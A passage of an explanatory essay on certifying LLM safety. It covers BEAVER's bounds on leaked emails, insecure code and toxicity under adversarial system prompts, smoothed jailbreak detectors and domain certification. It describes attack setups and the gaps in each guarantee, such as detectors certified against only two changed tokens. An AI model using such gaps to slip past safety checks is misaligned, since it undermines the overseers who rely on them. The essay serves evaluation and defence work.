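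For the bounds to cover the full tree, the leftover probability must count as unresolved. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) instead calculates exact probabilities for a trimmed tree. At each step, its program keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 90% or their number reaches a limit such as three, and sends the rest to a dead end. If each step keeps exactly 90%, about 35% of the probability is left after ten tokens. A result of zero for biased text would then cover only that 35%. BEAVER also discards very unlikely tokens to save memory, but it adds their probability to the unresolved part, so its bounds cover the full tree.

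### Five models and 900 prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the privacy task, the prompt lists five people's email addresses from a public collection of Enron emails and asks for a sixth person's, and the judge checks the response for any of 3,294 real addresses. In the code task, the prompt stops just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure, and pattern-matching rules check the model's continuation. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a provocative sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify scores the result. Each task has 300 prompts, drawn at random from combinations of a request and an adversarial system prompt.

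A prompt counts as risky if the probability of a compliant answer is below 0.9, meaning θ(x) is above 10%. It counts as safe if θ(x) is at most 10%, and it stays open if the bounds lie on both sides of 10%. The table lists the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts in that order.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
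| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The models differ most on toxicity, where Qwen3-4B has 54 risky prompts and 142 safe ones, while Gemma-3-12B has 281 risky prompts and 1 safe one. A model's rank also depends on the task. On insecure code, Qwen3-4B has almost as many risky prompts as Gemma-3-12B.

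In the privacy results, failures are concentrated on about half of the prompts. Qwen3-4B has an average θ of at least 48% over the 300 prompts, but θ is at most 10% on 147 of them, so the other 153 must have an average θ of at least 84%. Whether a person gets a real address therefore depends largely on which prompt they send. This is much closer to model B than to model A.

*BEAVER* reports proving 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as a sampling method did with the same budget. That method draws complete answers and adds the exact probability of each distinct one to F or G, which works badly when thousands of different answers are each very unlikely. Applying the Clopper–Pearson formula to the same draws would give much tighter bounds. The budget of 2,500 model runs allows 78 answers of 32 tokens, and if 20 of those were toxic, θ(x) would be above 17% with 95% confidence. A tester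 willing to accept a confidence level could thus easily identify many of the extra prompts by ordinary sampling, though BEAVER has the advantage of not needing one.

On insecure code, BEAVER left 40% to 54% of the prompts open, depending on the model. A refusal can take many forms, each with a probability below the tolerance, and these unresolved probabilities can add up to a large total. For Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of open code prompts from 176 to 99, but raised the average number of model runs per prompt from 219 to 6,126.

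### From single prompts back to a distribution

Wadhwa and colleagues also use these verdicts to build a two-level certificate. BEAVER first gives a verdict on each of the 300 sampled prompts without sampling answers. The Clopper–Pearson formula then converts the number of risky prompts into a 95% interval for the share of D that BEAVER would call risky. For Gemma-3-12B on the privacy task, 145 risky prompts out of 300 give an interval from 42.6% to 54.1%. For each of the five models, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts are risky.

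This certificate bounds the share of prompts on which the model fails more than 10% of the time, so unlike an ordinary certificate, it describes the spread of θ.

The 42% applies to each model separately. Each lower end has up to a 2.5% chance of being too high, so there is up to a 12.5% chance that at least one of the five is too high. Using the paper's 99% intervals instead, we can be at least 97.5% confident that each of the five models has more than 40% risky contexts.

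Unresolved prompts count as not risky. Resolving them could only increase the risky share, so the lower end of the interval is also a valid lower bound on the true share. The upper end limits only the share that BEAVER proves risky, as the appendix to *BEAVER* acknowledges.

For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the interval runs from 13.8% to 22.8%, but 22.8% is not a limit on how much of D is risky, because 104 of the 300 prompts are open. A safety claim would have to count those as risky too, which gives 158 out of 300 and an upper end of about 58%. For Gemma-3-12B, the same calculation would count 299 of the 300 prompts, so the certificate would rule out almost nothing.

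Prompts outside the sample still have no verdict. The certificate for Gemma on privacy implies that thousands of the 10,000 contexts in D are risky, but only 145 of them have been identified. In these experiments, a tester could also compute bounds for the rest. *BEAVER* reports an average of 0.4 seconds per privacy prompt and 4 to 5 seconds per prompt for the other tasks when many prompts are processed together. At these speeds, all 10,000 privacy contexts would take a little over an hour, and the 5,000 toxicity contexts about six hours, on one graphics processor (two for the largest model). Every prompt in D would then have its own bounds, with no sampling error at either level. Running every prompt is impossible for a distribution such as random strings of 100 tokens.

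### The conditions on a verdict

BEAVER requires the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models, though a company could run it internally on a private model. The calculated probabilities also vary slightly from run to run, as with the rounding differences at temperature 0, so the bounds are certain only for the probabilities computed in a given run. Repeating the same test changed 3 to 6 of 300 verdicts.

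Answers are limited to 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks, and an answer that reaches the limit counts as complete. These limits suit an email address or a line of code, but many harmful answers take longer to reach the harmful part. In one example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model opens with two sentences about how serious a crime bank robbery is, and then describes how robbers do it. A 32-token test would end during the warning. The computation needed for the search grows quickly with answer length because the tree has more branches.

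Each verdict also applies to only one decoding method. The main results use the model's own probabilities at temperature 1. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the toxicity test for Qwen3-4B with a temperature of 0.7 and common limits on unlikely tokens, the number of risky prompts fell from 52 to 45 and the number of safe ones rose from 144 to 234. When the model always took its most probable token, 31 were risky, 269 were safe and none were left open. A developer who has chosen a decoding method can verify that method directly, usually with less computation.

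Reasoning models are harder to bound because they write a chain of reasoning before their answer. BEAVER can bound the risk of the answer once a chain is fixed, but θ(x) is an average over all the chains the model might write. With 50 sampled chains per prompt, one reasoning model was risky after some chains and safe after others on 9 out of 10 code prompts. Bounding θ(x) would require sampling chains, so the bound would again hold only at some confidence level.

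More searching does not correct a judge's mistakes. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising the toxicity score that counts as a failure from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201, and both counts are correct for the definition of toxicity used.

### Every prompt close to a known one

A guarantee for untested prompts needs an argument that carries over from one prompt to another. Random smoothing provides one by adding noise to the prompt. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a safety detector, a model that decides whether a prompt is harmful.

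In one version, they make many copies of the prompt and blank out each token with probability β. Let g(x) be the share of the noisy copies that the detector flags. Suppose an attacker changes d tokens to produce a new prompt, x′. In a fraction β^d of the copies, all d changed positions are blank, and those copies look the same as they would have without the attack. Even if the detector misses every other copy of x′,

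g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − β^d).

With β = 0.1 and d = 2, the flagged share can fall by at most 99 percentage points. If the detector flags 99.5% of the noisy copies of a harmful request, it must therefore flag at least 0.5% of the noisy copies of every version with up to two changed tokens. For a 20-token request and a vocabulary of 50,000, this bound covers about 475 billion versions without requiring anyone to test them.

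But 0.5% is a small share, so the system has to treat a prompt as harmful on very little evidence. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, or about one flagged copy in 22,000. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the guarantee then covered changes to an average of 2.00 tokens on 50 harmful requests. Replacing tokens with random ones instead of blanks gave an average of 2.02. When they recalculated some of their results with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the guarantee covered no changes. They chose the low threshold by checking it against ordinary prompts, but did not separately measure how often it would block harmless requests.

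Estimating g(x) also takes a lot of computation. The experiments used a million noisy copies of each request. A deployed system would need fewer, but if the true share of flagged copies is at the threshold, it would still need about 65,000 copies of each incoming prompt for a 95% chance of seeing even one flag.

The 99% confidence in these results applies to each request separately, and Chen and colleagues state that they don't correct for testing 50 requests. For each request, one estimate of g(x) supports the guarantee for all the nearby versions, so the 99% covers that whole neighbourhood but not all 50 neighbourhoods together. If every estimate had an independent 1% chance of being too high, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of the 50 was. Joint confidence of 99% would require 99.98% confidence for each request.

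Two tokens is not much protection, since the jailbreak attacks in the same paper add 20. The guarantee also has a natural limit, because changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless, and a detector that still flagged it would be wrong. In the researchers' own annotation, the harmful meaning of these requests survives any change of up to about two tokens on average. The guarantee covers the detector, not the model's answers, so it limits θ(x′) only if the system blocks everything the detector flags.

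Smoothing can give a stronger guarantee under stronger assumptions. The certificate for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that randomly alters characters in the prompt, assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack will probably fail. Both guarantees depend on a property of the attack that a defender can't check for attacks that don't exist yet.

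### Every prompt, but one answer at a time

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that holds for every possible prompt. The bound is meant for systems with a narrow purpose, such as a medical chatbot that shouldn't help with tax fraud. A small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject, checks each answer from the main model without access to the prompt.

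Let L(y|x) be the probability that the main model gives answer y to prompt x, and G(y) the probability that the guide model gives to the same text. For an answer of N tokens, the system releases y only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y),

where k controls how strict the check is. Otherwise it asks the main model for another answer, and it declines after T attempts. On each attempt, the chance that the main model proposes y and the system releases it is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Over T attempts,

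P(the system outputs y, given x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so an attacker can't raise the bound by rewriting the prompt. The bound also has no confidence level. How tight it is depends heavily on the guide model. Suppose k = 5, T = 1 and an unwanted answer has 40 tokens. The bound is about 10^−20 if the guide model gives each token a probability of 1%, and about 0.2 if it gives each token 3%.

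This bounds the probability of one answer, whereas θ(x) is the total probability of all the unwanted ones. In principle we could add up the bounds for every unwanted answer, but Emde and colleagues explain that there are far too many to list. The total could also exceed 1, which would make it useless as a bound on a probability. If a trillion unwanted answers each had a bound of 10^−10, the sum would be 100. Emde and colleagues therefore report the largest bound on any single answer, and calculate it for a finite set of examples.

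They overlook this difference in their example of how to use the number. For a system that handles ten requests a second, and an operator who can tolerate one unwanted answer from the example set per year, they recommend a limit of about 10^−9. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so that limit allows each answer in the set to occur 0.3 times a year on average. If the set contains 1,000 answers, it allows about 300 unwanted answers a year in total.

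The check also rejects some good answers. In the medical test, with a limit of 10^−5 on every example answer, the check rejected 15% of answers on the permitted subject. The score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, fell from 73.4% to 66.7% at that limit and to 47.7% at 10^−10.

The proof works because the guide model is not given the prompt, but this also causes mistakes. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot's guide model accepts "Once a year" because it is a sensible answer about tax returns. The system might then give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower.
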